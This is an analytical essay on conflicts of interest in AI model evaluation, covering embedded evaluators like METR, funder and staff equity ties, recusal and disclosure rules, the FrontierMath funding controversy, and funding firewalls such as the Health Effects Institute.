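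The terms on ending an arrangement may matter most, because an evaluator's other rights are worth little if the company can end the evaluator's access when a dispute begins. Gyges quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. A company can also abandon such a commitment on its own, which is the core of Gyges's complaint that METR has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss.

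The law does little to stop a lab from dropping METR. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and the Illinois law requires a yearly audit. Both make it harder for a lab to go without an evaluator, but neither requires it to keep a particular one. A lab could replace METR with a more lenient firm and still meet its obligations.

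Anthropic has staked some of its own reputation on the arrangement, which protects METR better. If it expelled METR after a critical report, journalists and legislators would notice, especially now that the company has public shareholders. The protection is much weaker against less sudden or visible changes, such as gradually reducing access, answering questions more slowly or not renewing an expired agreement.

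An evaluator can bargain for terms that make it hard to end the arrangement quietly. The agreement could run for a fixed period, with notice required before either side ends it early. The evaluator should keep the right to announce that the arrangement has ended, say why it thinks so, and publish its findings up to that point. A company would give up little by agreeing, unless it expected to want the evaluator gone. The evaluator also has to be willing to leave if the company breaks the agreement, a threat that is more credible if it has financial reserves.

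Access can also bring restrictions for evaluators' staff. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could supervise evaluators, limit what they take away and use contractual cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave. These rules may discourage good researchers from joining an evaluator. They would also slow movement between evaluators and labs, and critics see that movement as a problem in itself.

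### The Forum's letter and the case against its members

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published an open letter in 2026 on the conditions that embedded evaluation should meet. One condition is that companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The Forum's members are among the organizations that labs would be likely to hire, so they would have to meet this standard themselves.

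In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of them don't. With help from AI, he mapped the connections between AI companies, the charities that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar) and the Forum's members. Throughout, he sees a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help create evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. He acknowledges a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

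His example is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley had been an adviser on policy and ethics at OpenAI, a researcher at a Georgetown University center with effective altruist funding, and a program director at Longview. Bak-Coleman says that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, and he doesn't claim that Hedley is biased. He takes this standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, where the test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving".

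The comparison is effective, but the map doesn't show how much influence each connection carries. After spending time at OpenAI, Hedley helped organize a 2025 open letter urging state attorneys general to stop the company's planned restructuring. Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is a METR board member who used to advise Transluce. That link between two evaluators shows that the field is small, but not that a lab has influence over either of them.

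The argument about money is stronger. Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some billionaires have moved their lab shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answered that he was criticizing the structure and how the public would see it, not anyone's motives. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer supports him, since it may have left their grantees as dependent on Anthropic's share price as before. The reply he expected fails for an evaluator funded mainly by the couple.

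It works better for METR, whose wider range of funders includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Members of the Forum probably differ a good deal in this respect, and a label like "independent" hides the differences. The Forum could answer much of the criticism by defining "meaningfully independent" in numbers. For instance, it could cap the share of a member's budget that may come from wealth derived from any one lab, including wealth that reaches the member through its funders, and report which members exceed the cap.

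A cap would do nothing about groupthink. Transformer points out that many of the organizations monitoring companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with many Anthropic employees. The best remedy is probably to have evaluators from other backgrounds examine the same evidence. Labs would have to give those evaluators comparable access, and some of the evaluators would need time to learn how to use it.

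### Anthropic's rule for its reviewers

Anthropic had a rule against reviewers with a financial interest in the company. In October it restated the rule more broadly, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally.

These words leave several cases open. A nonprofit that still holds shares given by an Anthropic employee clearly has a financial interest. If it sells them the same week, it owns no equity but may hope for another gift next year. An evaluator may own no equity and take nothing from Anthropic's staff, but its main funder may be a foundation that holds a lot of Anthropic shares. If METR's research relies heavily on free tokens from Anthropic, one could argue that METR depends on the company operationally.

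Anthropic decides which of these cases break the rule, and that gives it some power over its critics. It could reject an evaluator that had once accepted a small gift from one of its engineers, while overlooking larger ties in an evaluator it liked. An evaluator can protect itself by adopting and publishing a stricter rule. METR, for example, bans gifts from lab employees, so Anthropic could hardly claim that METR had taken its employees' money.

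Karnofsky said Anthropic employees could be "a major source of donations" for potential reviewers, so a rule that reviewers must refuse those donations could affect many organizations. The employees who care most about AI safety are also the most likely to know the reviewers, admire their work and want to fund it. If reviewers must refuse, the money will go to safety groups that never review Anthropic. That is good if those groups do useful work, but it could leave the people who check the company with far less money than the people who do research it likes.

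An evaluator that takes money from one lab's employees still has a conflict of interest if it reviews only other labs. For example, an evaluator with OpenAI donors would satisfy Anthropic's rule but have a reason to be harsh on Anthropic. Readers would have as much cause to doubt its criticism of Anthropic as its praise of OpenAI. Refusing donations from the employees of every frontier lab avoids this problem, but the evaluator has to turn down more money.

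Most Anthropic employees will become able to donate large amounts of shares in spring 2027, so an organization that may want to review Anthropic should settle its rule on accepting such gifts before then. Even if it later returns a gift, critics will still be able to point out that it took the money.

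## Disclosing conflicts and stepping aside from decisions

An organization can turn down every gift from a lab and still employ people who own the lab's shares, used to work there or are married to someone who does. Boards usually handle such ties by requiring staff to disclose them and keeping conflicted people out of particular decisions. This takes little effort and works well when one person has the conflict, but it works badly when the funder itself has it or when nearly everyone who could take over the decision has it too.

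### Coefficient Giving's procedure

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of the grantmaker's internal rules, is a useful model. Staff who investigate or recommend grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and update it at least once a year. They disclose family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supports them financially, former employers, mentors, and mentees when any of these people or organizations overlap with their grants. At the start of each grant or renewal, they must make sure that their manager and everyone else who approves it know about any conflict.

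Coefficient's legal team reviews the lists and consults the leadership, and sometimes the person concerned. It then recommends a response based on how strong the conflict is, whether someone suitable could take over, and how biased the decision might be or look. The mildest response is to tell the other approvers about the conflict. The team can also ask for an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant.

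Coefficient's policy also requires staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50 and get approval before accepting outside pay, and it discourages them from joining grantees' boards. Employees aren't penalized for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose can count against them.

Coefficient decides case by case. A smaller organization without a legal team could set defaults in advance, which would also spare colleagues from having to judge one another's relationships:

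| Staff member's tie to a lab | Default when the work concerns that lab or a competitor |
|---|---|
| Left a job there over four years ago and owns no shares | Tell the people who approve the work |
| Left within the past four years, or has a close friend or mentor there | Tell the approvers and have an independent reviewer check the conclusions |
| Owns shares, has a partner there or is discussing a job | Take no part |

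The four-year limit comes from the scientific journal PNAS, which asks authors about interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. The table's rule for partners is stricter than the one in Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, which bars a reporter whose spouse works at an AI company from covering that company but allows them to cover its competitors if the article discloses the tie.

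When American heart associations write medical guidelines, an expert with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A grantmaker could do the same when the person with the conflict knows the most about a subject, though that person might still sway the decision by persuading the others.

An organization should also total what each person gets from a lab, because small ties can add up. MIT (2017) does this for its researchers, counting pay, sponsored travel and equity from the same company together.

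### What the published policy omits

Coefficient defines a conflict as a clash between "an individual's private interests" and that person's duties. By that definition, an employee with a few thousand dollars of lab shares has a conflict. But the summary contains no procedure for the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit. Since the couple can't keep the proceeds, that stake arguably isn't a private interest, even though their grant budget may depend on it.

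Coefficient could fill this gap by publishing which labs its major donors and their foundations have stakes in, and roughly how large those stakes are. It could repeat this information beside every grant to an organization that judges one of those labs. This would cost almost nothing, but donors might dislike it.

The procedure also requires a reviewer without the conflict. Suppose eight of a grantmaker's ten AI specialists have close friends at Anthropic. If all eight stepped aside, two people would have to assess every grant that concerned the company. Because Coefficient considers whether other reviewers are available, it may well respond less strictly to conflicts that more of its staff share. A funder in this position could pay reviewers from financial auditing or drug regulation to check a sample of its decisions. These reviewers would need time to learn the subject and would miss things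 that insiders would catch, but they wouldn't have to worry about disappointing friends at the labs.

Recusal is especially hard at board level. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna, Moskovitz, Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld make up the board of the company that employs its grantmakers. If Tuna and Moskovitz stepped aside from a decision about Anthropic, that would leave Berger, who is the chief executive, and Hassenfeld, who founded GiveWell with Karnofsky. Coefficient's research organization has the same board, except that Rakesh Mehta sits in Hassenfeld's place. The Good Ventures foundation had no employees in 2025 and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy, so it offered no second opinion. Coefficient could add two directors with no ties to any lab and let them decide matters in which the couple or the chief executive has a conflict, though the couple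 would have to give up some control over their own money.

The rule on staff investments also has a gap. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, which Coefficient doesn't publish. This stops them from trading on what grantees tell them, but it doesn't make them sell shares they already own. If Anthropic were on the list, an employee who had bought its shares earlier would apparently have to keep them and would still have a conflict of interest.

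Finally, the disclosures stay inside Coefficient, though in 2017 Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed Karnofsky's relationships with people connected to OpenAI. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it has not dealt with. Publishing personal ties intrudes on people's privacy, including that of partners who never agreed to it, so a funder could leave out the names. It might write, for example, that the original investigator's partner works at Anthropic and that a colleague took over the grant.

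### Past jobs and job offers

Evaluators have a shared standard for disclosing conflicts, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment question covers only whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no.

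He found both situations at METR. One person who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, and METR answered no to the employment question. Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, but METR did not mention his previous job in the report's checklist.

The job talks are less damning than they sound, because Bak-Coleman's evidence is METR's own disclosure in the published assessment. Still, readers couldn't tell from the disclosure what the person would have written without the talks. American law bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Evaluators should adopt the same rule. They would lose one person from one assessment, usually for a few months.

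A ban on people who recently worked at a lab would hurt evaluators much more, because they would lose those people's expertise. If such people have sold their shares, it is reasonable to let them take part with disclosure and a second reviewer.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose any stake held in it by a competitor of the company it is assessing, but doesn't expressly bar that competitor from controlling it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in 2026. He says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if Anthropic still owns a stake, it could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, and Goodfire's staff can't remove that conflict by recusing themselves, because the stake is in their employer.

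### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and later served as its director of AI strategy while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic. He was also an unpaid adviser to METR, whose *Holden Karnofsky* page discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles more dangerous models.

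Karnofsky is not on either of the boards that Coefficient Giving lists, and he was not on either board in Open Philanthropy's 2025 list, so he has no vote in its governance. Board lists don't show whether he still gives informal advice, so Coefficient would have to disclose that publicly.

While he worked there, he could have recused himself from individual grants, leaving someone else to decide whether to fund METR, for instance. Recusal wouldn't have worked for strategy. A funder's choice between supporting research on voluntary company policies and supporting campaigns to halt AI development affects Anthropic either way, and a director of AI strategy who stepped aside from every such choice would have had little left to do.

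American ethics rules for federal officials generally treat a spouse's shares as the official's own, and they prohibit a holding if it would force the official to step aside from matters central to the job. Under such rules, Karnofsky would have had to change jobs unless Amodei sold her Anthropic shares.

He may not have made decisions to please Anthropic, since he already believed in 2017, before the company existed, that a safety funder should work closely with a leading lab. But this history also means outsiders can't check his motives, because someone who sincerely believed in cooperation would have recommended many of the same things as someone protecting his wife's company.

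Coefficient can't recuse Karnofsky now that he has left, but it can apply its rules to the people he trained. Because investigators must list mentors and close friends, anyone close to him should have to disclose that relationship before handling a grant that affects Anthropic. But his influence on whom the organization hired and what it chose to fund will remain even if everyone discloses their ties. Berger, the current chief executive, used to run Open Philanthropy jointly with him.

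Anthropic could keep Karnofsky out of choosing outside reviewers and negotiating with them. It would lose some useful knowledge of the field, but METR would find it easier to persuade outsiders that it had not won the job through old friendships.

### When staff own lab shares

Organizations differ on whether staff may own shares at all. Apollo Research's recusal rule covers only interests in the company under evaluation, so, taken literally, it would let an owner of OpenAI shares evaluate Anthropic. Transformer bars its staff from owning funds that focus on AI or individual stocks in companies it covers.

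A ban on owning lab shares suits small organizations better than recusal does. If three of a nonprofit evaluator's ten researchers own Anthropic shares, recusal keeps all three off every project about Anthropic. Selling the shares solves the problem permanently, but the researchers pay tax on their gains and, unlike federal officials who have to sell, can't postpone it. Many former Anthropic employees also can't sell most of their shares yet, so an evaluator that hires them now will have to use recusal until they can.

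The problem is worse for people who do safety work inside a lab, because they usually get much of their pay in shares. When Carlsmith announced he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character, a critic asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. The critic thought someone in his position should first make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that more training or a release was unsafe.

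Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias his beliefs or lead him to put shareholders' interests above the world's. Refusing the shares would go far toward fixing this, though an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary. But he wanted to be able to donate the money, help his family and choose his future work freely, so he planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or the situation changed. He also noted that he would have a conflict even before he received any shares, because he would get them only if he stayed long enough.

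Another Anthropic employee replied that owning shares had almost no effect on their decisions. They had pledged half of their shares to charity, and colleagues had pledged far more, so even without shares of their own they would have had nearly as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They thought that friends and workplace influenced a person's views much more than shares did. Critics answered that people often don't notice what influences them.

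Employees' pledges to donate shares can make the conflict of interest bigger. With a three-to-one match, an employee who gives away half of $10 million in shares leaves a charity holding $20 million in shares. If a warning about a model then lowers the share price by 5 percent, the employee loses $250,000 instead of the $500,000 they would have lost without donating, but the charity loses $1 million. An employee who cares about the charity's work may be more reluctant to give the warning than before the pledge.

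One participant cared more about Carlsmith's shares than the other employee's, because outsiders might someday need to trust Carlsmith's word. Another suggested that a warning is more persuasive when it costs the speaker money. That probably holds among colleagues who own the same shares. The public is less likely to be convinced, since many people already suspect that labs talk about AI's dangers to make their products sound impressive.

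A better solution, which Carlsmith himself raised, is to pay safety staff the same total amount in cash. If they had to take a pay cut instead, talented people would have a reason to prefer jobs that make models more capable. Because Anthropic's shares now trade every day, the company can easily calculate a fair cash amount. An employee paid in cash would miss any rise in the shares and would presumably lose the donation match. The policy doesn't have to cover the whole company, since it matters most for the few people whose judgment can delay a release.

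### Ties to one company and ties to several

Drug regulation offers evidence on which financial ties matter most. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2014 the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study comparing the votes of almost 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011 with their financial ties.

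A typical member had about a 52 percent chance of voting for the company that made the drug. The chance was about 63 percent for members with financial ties only to that company, and about 84 percent for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

The figures suggest that someone who advises only one lab deserves more suspicion than someone who has advised several. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who owns an index fund is less of a worry than one who owns stock only in Anthropic. The figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire experts who already like their products.

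But the reassuring result about multiple ties applies to only some AI questions. A drug company's competitors often gain when regulators reject its drug, so ties to both the company and its competitors may pull an expert in opposite directions. Labs also compete, so ties to several could balance out when an evaluator compares their models. They would not balance out when a reviewer considers whether the law should stop every lab from training more powerful systems. All the labs would lose money under such a law, so a reviewer with ties to all of them would have more reason to oppose it than a reviewer with ties to one.

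Recusal is more urgent for AI evaluators than another study of the same committees would suggest. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Leaving out members with conflicts would have made many votes less favorable to the drug under review, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting. These committees had enough members without conflicts to outvote the rest, but a handful of people usually write an AI evaluation together, without a vote. The person who drafts the summary may have more influence than everyone else.

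### What happens when people disclose a conflict

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which about 150 people acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which the experimenters disclosed to only some of the estimators.

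| How advisers earned more | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High guesses, estimators not told | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, estimators told | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the increase of about $4 in the advisers' suggestions. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel that a warning has relieved them of the duty to be fair.

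Someone reading a heavily redacted evaluation is in much the same position as the estimators, since they can't inspect the evidence and don't know how far to discount the conclusions. The finding about discounting therefore probably carries over to AI. The increase in advisers' bias is less certain to carry over, because the advisers were anonymous and would never deal with the estimators again, while evaluators sign their reports, work with colleagues who can object, and need people to believe their future reports.

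The estimators also had no way to get another adviser. At Coefficient, an investigator discloses a conflict to people who can assign the grant to another investigator. A newspaper reader who finds a conflict in a footnote can only trust the report less. A board should therefore require staff to disclose conflicts early to someone who can replace them on the decision, and treat publication as a supplement.

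Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down when they would have to disclose it. Researchers who own lab shares have that choice because they can sell, but researchers whose conflict comes from their employer's main donor don't.

### Disclosures that came too late

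In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel, but only after the British news outlet Byline Times had reported on them. A panel of AI experts will nearly always include people with ties to companies, and governments may reasonably decide that it needs those people. If the UN had published every member's ties when it appointed them, readers could have taken those ties into account. Even a harmless tie looks deliberately hidden when a journalist reports it first.

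Epoch AI's failure did more damage, because it affected people who had already done the work. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's funding to its paper around the same day.

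In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

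Epoch had agreed to a contract that stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement in advance, so mathematicians who objected to helping OpenAI lost the chance to refuse. The public also had to take OpenAI's score on trust, since the company had seen the answers. Neither problem proves that OpenAI cheated.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would have access to the problems and how the problems would be used. It also published an account of OpenAI's rights and began publishing its own test results with a statement about the conflict. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but the difference could have had innocent explanations. The released model was different, OpenAI had allowed more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had used a newer set of problems. Still,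 without Epoch's test the public would have had only OpenAI's figure.

The most valuable change went beyond disclosure. Epoch began withholding from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems in the original collection and 20 in a later, harder one. Outsiders can use those problems to check whether a model does just as well when its developer has never seen the answers. OpenAI still paid for the benchmark, but people no longer had to rely on anyone's promise to trust a high score on those problems.

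## Firewalls between funders and the work they pay for

A firewall consists of rules or separate bodies that stop funders from influencing the work they pay for. Epoch's withheld solutions similarly protect work from its funder. A board needs a firewall mainly when the funder itself has the conflict of interest, because recusal removes only individuals from a decision.

### What a firewall has to block

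| What a funder could do | Tool that blocks it | How the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose grantees who are likely to agree with it | An intermediary that chooses the grantees | The funder can replace the intermediary |
| Steer grantees away from awkward questions | An independent board that sets the agenda | The organization's founding purpose already rules those questions out |
| Edit, delay or bury results | A contract that guarantees publication | Exceptions for confidential material grow too broad |
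| Stop paying after bad news | Long, unrestricted grants paid in advance | The grant nears its end and the grantee wants another |

The threat of not renewing a grant is the hardest to remove, because the funder never has to state it. Suppose a foundation promises an evaluator $10 million over five years, and at the end of the second year the evaluator publishes a report that embarrasses a lab the foundation likes. If the foundation pays yearly, it can stop paying, leaving the evaluator with only its reserves. Had it paid everything at the start, the evaluator would still have $6 million, enough for three more years.

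That protection shrinks as the evaluator spends the money, and by the fifth year its managers will worry about renewal as much as any other grantee's managers do. The foundation can prevent this by deciding on the next grant at the end of the third year. A refusal would then leave the evaluator two years to find another funder.

The grant should also be unrestricted. If it covers only one named project, the funder has chosen the question, and paying in advance does little good.

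### How American tax law leaves advocacy short of money

US law also limits what work some funders can pay for. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which include most nonprofits that do AI safety research, may not support political candidates. Many choose a formula that lets them spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their budget, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a $10 million budget can spend $650,000 on lobbying, and at most a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity with a $100 million budget can spend only $1 million on lobbying.

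Section 501(c)(4) covers advocacy groups, which may lobby for their cause without limit. They may also support candidates, as long as this isn't their primary activity. Gifts to these groups aren't tax-deductible, unlike gifts to charities, and the groups don't have to name their donors publicly.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face the strictest rules. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, and a further 100 percent if it doesn't correct the mistake. It may give general support to a charity that lobbies, provided it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. When it funds a specific project, it can safely cover only the part of the budget that isn't lobbying. It can give to a 501(c)(4) group only for charitable purposes, and it has to check how the group spends the money.

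These rules leave advocacy short of money even if no donor intends it. A donor in the top tax bracket who gives a charity $1 million in shares can save about $350,000 in federal income tax, so the gift costs the donor $650,000. At the same cost to the donor, an advocacy group gets only $650,000. Money already in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund can hardly pay for lobbying. Moskovitz and Tuna could give an advocacy group as much as they liked from their personal fortune, but not from the billions in Good Ventures. A foundation employee choosing between a research grant and an advocacy grant that needs a lawyer's attention will often choose the research grant because it is simpler.

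Companies don't face the tax that foundations do on grants for lobbying, so a lab can make a large donation to an advocacy group more easily than Good Ventures can. The law therefore pushes advocates toward the donors with the most obvious conflict of interest. It also gives foundations a reason to build firewalls, because a foundation can support a charity that lobbies if it lets the charity decide how to use the grant.

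### A firewall that held: the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress told vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected people's health. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and the result was what Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit, to produce findings that both could accept. Greenbaum was its president.

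The head of EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors. One committee chooses studies by open competition, and the other reviews the results. HEI publishes all results, favorable or not, with the review committee's commentary. Sponsors help set priorities for a five-year research plan, which comes with five years of funding, but have no say in choosing or overseeing studies. HEI also takes no policy positions, because its board fears that people would read later findings as a defense of them.

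HEI's firewall is strongest on the choice of researchers and on publication. It is weaker on the choice of questions, because sponsors influence the broad plan. The five-year funding gives some protection against a sponsor leaving. HEI's two main sponsors also have opposing interests, so a company that quit over an unwelcome finding would leave its regulator as the main sponsor.

HEI's best-known test came from the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the city with the dirtiest air than in the one with the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other risks. This work and a larger study that used American Cancer Society data supported EPA's 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the studies and wanted the underlying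 data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

HEI gave an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, full access to the data on condition that it protect the participants' privacy. The team audited the records, repeated the original analysis and then tried other methods. Its 2000 report confirmed the original findings. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among less educated people, and that sulfur dioxide was associated with deaths too, which the original analysis had not emphasized. HEI, which vehicle makers helped to fund, had strengthened the case for rules likely to cost them money.

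The result pleased HEI's other main sponsor, EPA, which had based its limits on the studies, so it was a weaker test of HEI's independence than a finding that upset both sponsors would have been. Still, EPA had also asked for the reanalysis, and it would have been badly embarrassed if the studies had failed.

AI evaluators could copy this procedure for redactions. When a lab removes the most informative evidence from a report, it could show that evidence to a panel it didn't choose. The panel could publish its opinion on whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions, without revealing secrets.

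HEI's money is now less secure than its procedures. Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page describes its funding from EPA and industry as typically balanced. The accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) show the balance slipping:

| Year to 30 June | EPA grants for air pollution research | Industry contributions | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.3 million | $5.3 million | $8.4 million |
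| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.3 million | $5.9 million |

EPA's share of these two sources fell from 45 to 30 percent. The agency had given $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's total income in 2025, but mainly through contracts for a separate energy research program. If HEI kept losing money at the 2025 rate, its net assets would run out in a little over two years.

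HEI's position may get worse, because EPA has broken up its Office of Research and Development, which is on HEI's sponsor list. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes the breakup and the support it got from some of industry's allies. The designers of HEI's firewall worried about vehicle makers, but the government is the sponsor now pulling back on its core research. A nonprofit that replaces lab money with government money should therefore ask for the same protection against losing that money.

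### A firewall that failed to persuade: the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new nonprofit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The foundation promised that it would have its own board and research agenda, own its data and be free to publish. On paper, these rules dealt with most of the ways a funder can influence research.

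The World Health Organization (WHO) announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and urged governments and public health groups not to work with it either. It argued that the tobacco industry's interests fundamentally conflict with public health, and pointed out that Philip Morris was still fighting taxes, graphic warnings and other measures known to reduce smoking. In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take the foundation's money.

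WHO objected to what the company did elsewhere, which no rule inside the foundation could have changed. The foundation's purpose was also a problem. Much of its work looked at moving smokers to less harmful products, which Philip Morris was selling, so the company could benefit from that agenda without interfering with any single study. Tess Legg and colleagues at the University of Bath reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that the foundation had spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018.

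The 12-year pledge was less secure than its length suggested because the company paid in installments. In 2020 the two sides revised the agreement and cut the planned payments roughly in half. They ended it in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million from Philip Morris, equal to about a year and a half of payments at the original rate. The foundation said it would take no more money from the tobacco industry, and in 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

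The final payment removed the company's power to threaten to stop paying, as a firewall should. But it came six years too late to change many minds, and anti-tobacco groups dismissed the new name as rebranding.

A critic who sees AI labs as the new tobacco companies will probably reject any firewall around their money, however good. The comparison is partly unfair, because cigarette makers had spent decades paying for misleading science and AI labs have no comparable record. But WHO's complaint about taxes and warnings applies to AI labs too. If a lab lobbies against a safety rule while funding safety research, outsiders will judge the research partly by the lobbying.

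### Two AI funds

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up to pay for outside research on testing AI models. The four companies and several philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, contributed. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from outside experts, company employees and people with grantmaking experience.

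While Meridian ran the fund, it stood between the companies and the grantees, though company employees still advised it. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum took over the fund. That removed the main part of the firewall without anyone deciding to weaken it. The companies could restore it by handing the fund to another independent grantmaker and letting the outside donors veto any replacement.

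The companies had also decided in advance that the money would go to research on testing. That research is useful, but a researcher who wanted to study whether companies should build the models at all would need other funding. An applicant should insist on a written right to publish without approval. The threat of not having a grant renewed matters less here because the fund is small. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood Research was more than three times the fund's initial sum.

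The Youth AI Safety Institute has a sharper conflict of interest, because it rates its funders' products. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films and technology for parents, launched the Institute in May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year. The Institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media (2026) said the Institute alone decides its standards and evaluations and has full editorial independence. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars funders' current employees and affiliates from its board of advisers.

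Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* columnist who had joined the Institute, wrote that its funders have no say over publication and that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* had never affected his own criticism of Amazon. In response, the technology blogger Gruber (2026) wished the project well but was skeptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". When Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, asked Bruce Reed, who leads the Institute, about conflicts of interest, Reed said that companies yell at Common Sense all the time over its ratings and that it would stay fiercely independent.

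Common Sense's record supports him to some extent. It rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk" before the Institute existed, so those ratings can't show how the Institute will treat companies that now help pay its staff. It would be much better evidence if the Institute rated a funder's new product harshly and the funder then gave money for another year.

The Institute's promises cover publication well but the choice of questions less well, because Reed also said his team deals directly with top people at the companies and wants them involved from the outset. Companies have to be involved to fix their products, but they could use that contact to argue for standards they already meet. The Institute could reduce this risk by publishing companies' comments on its draft standards.

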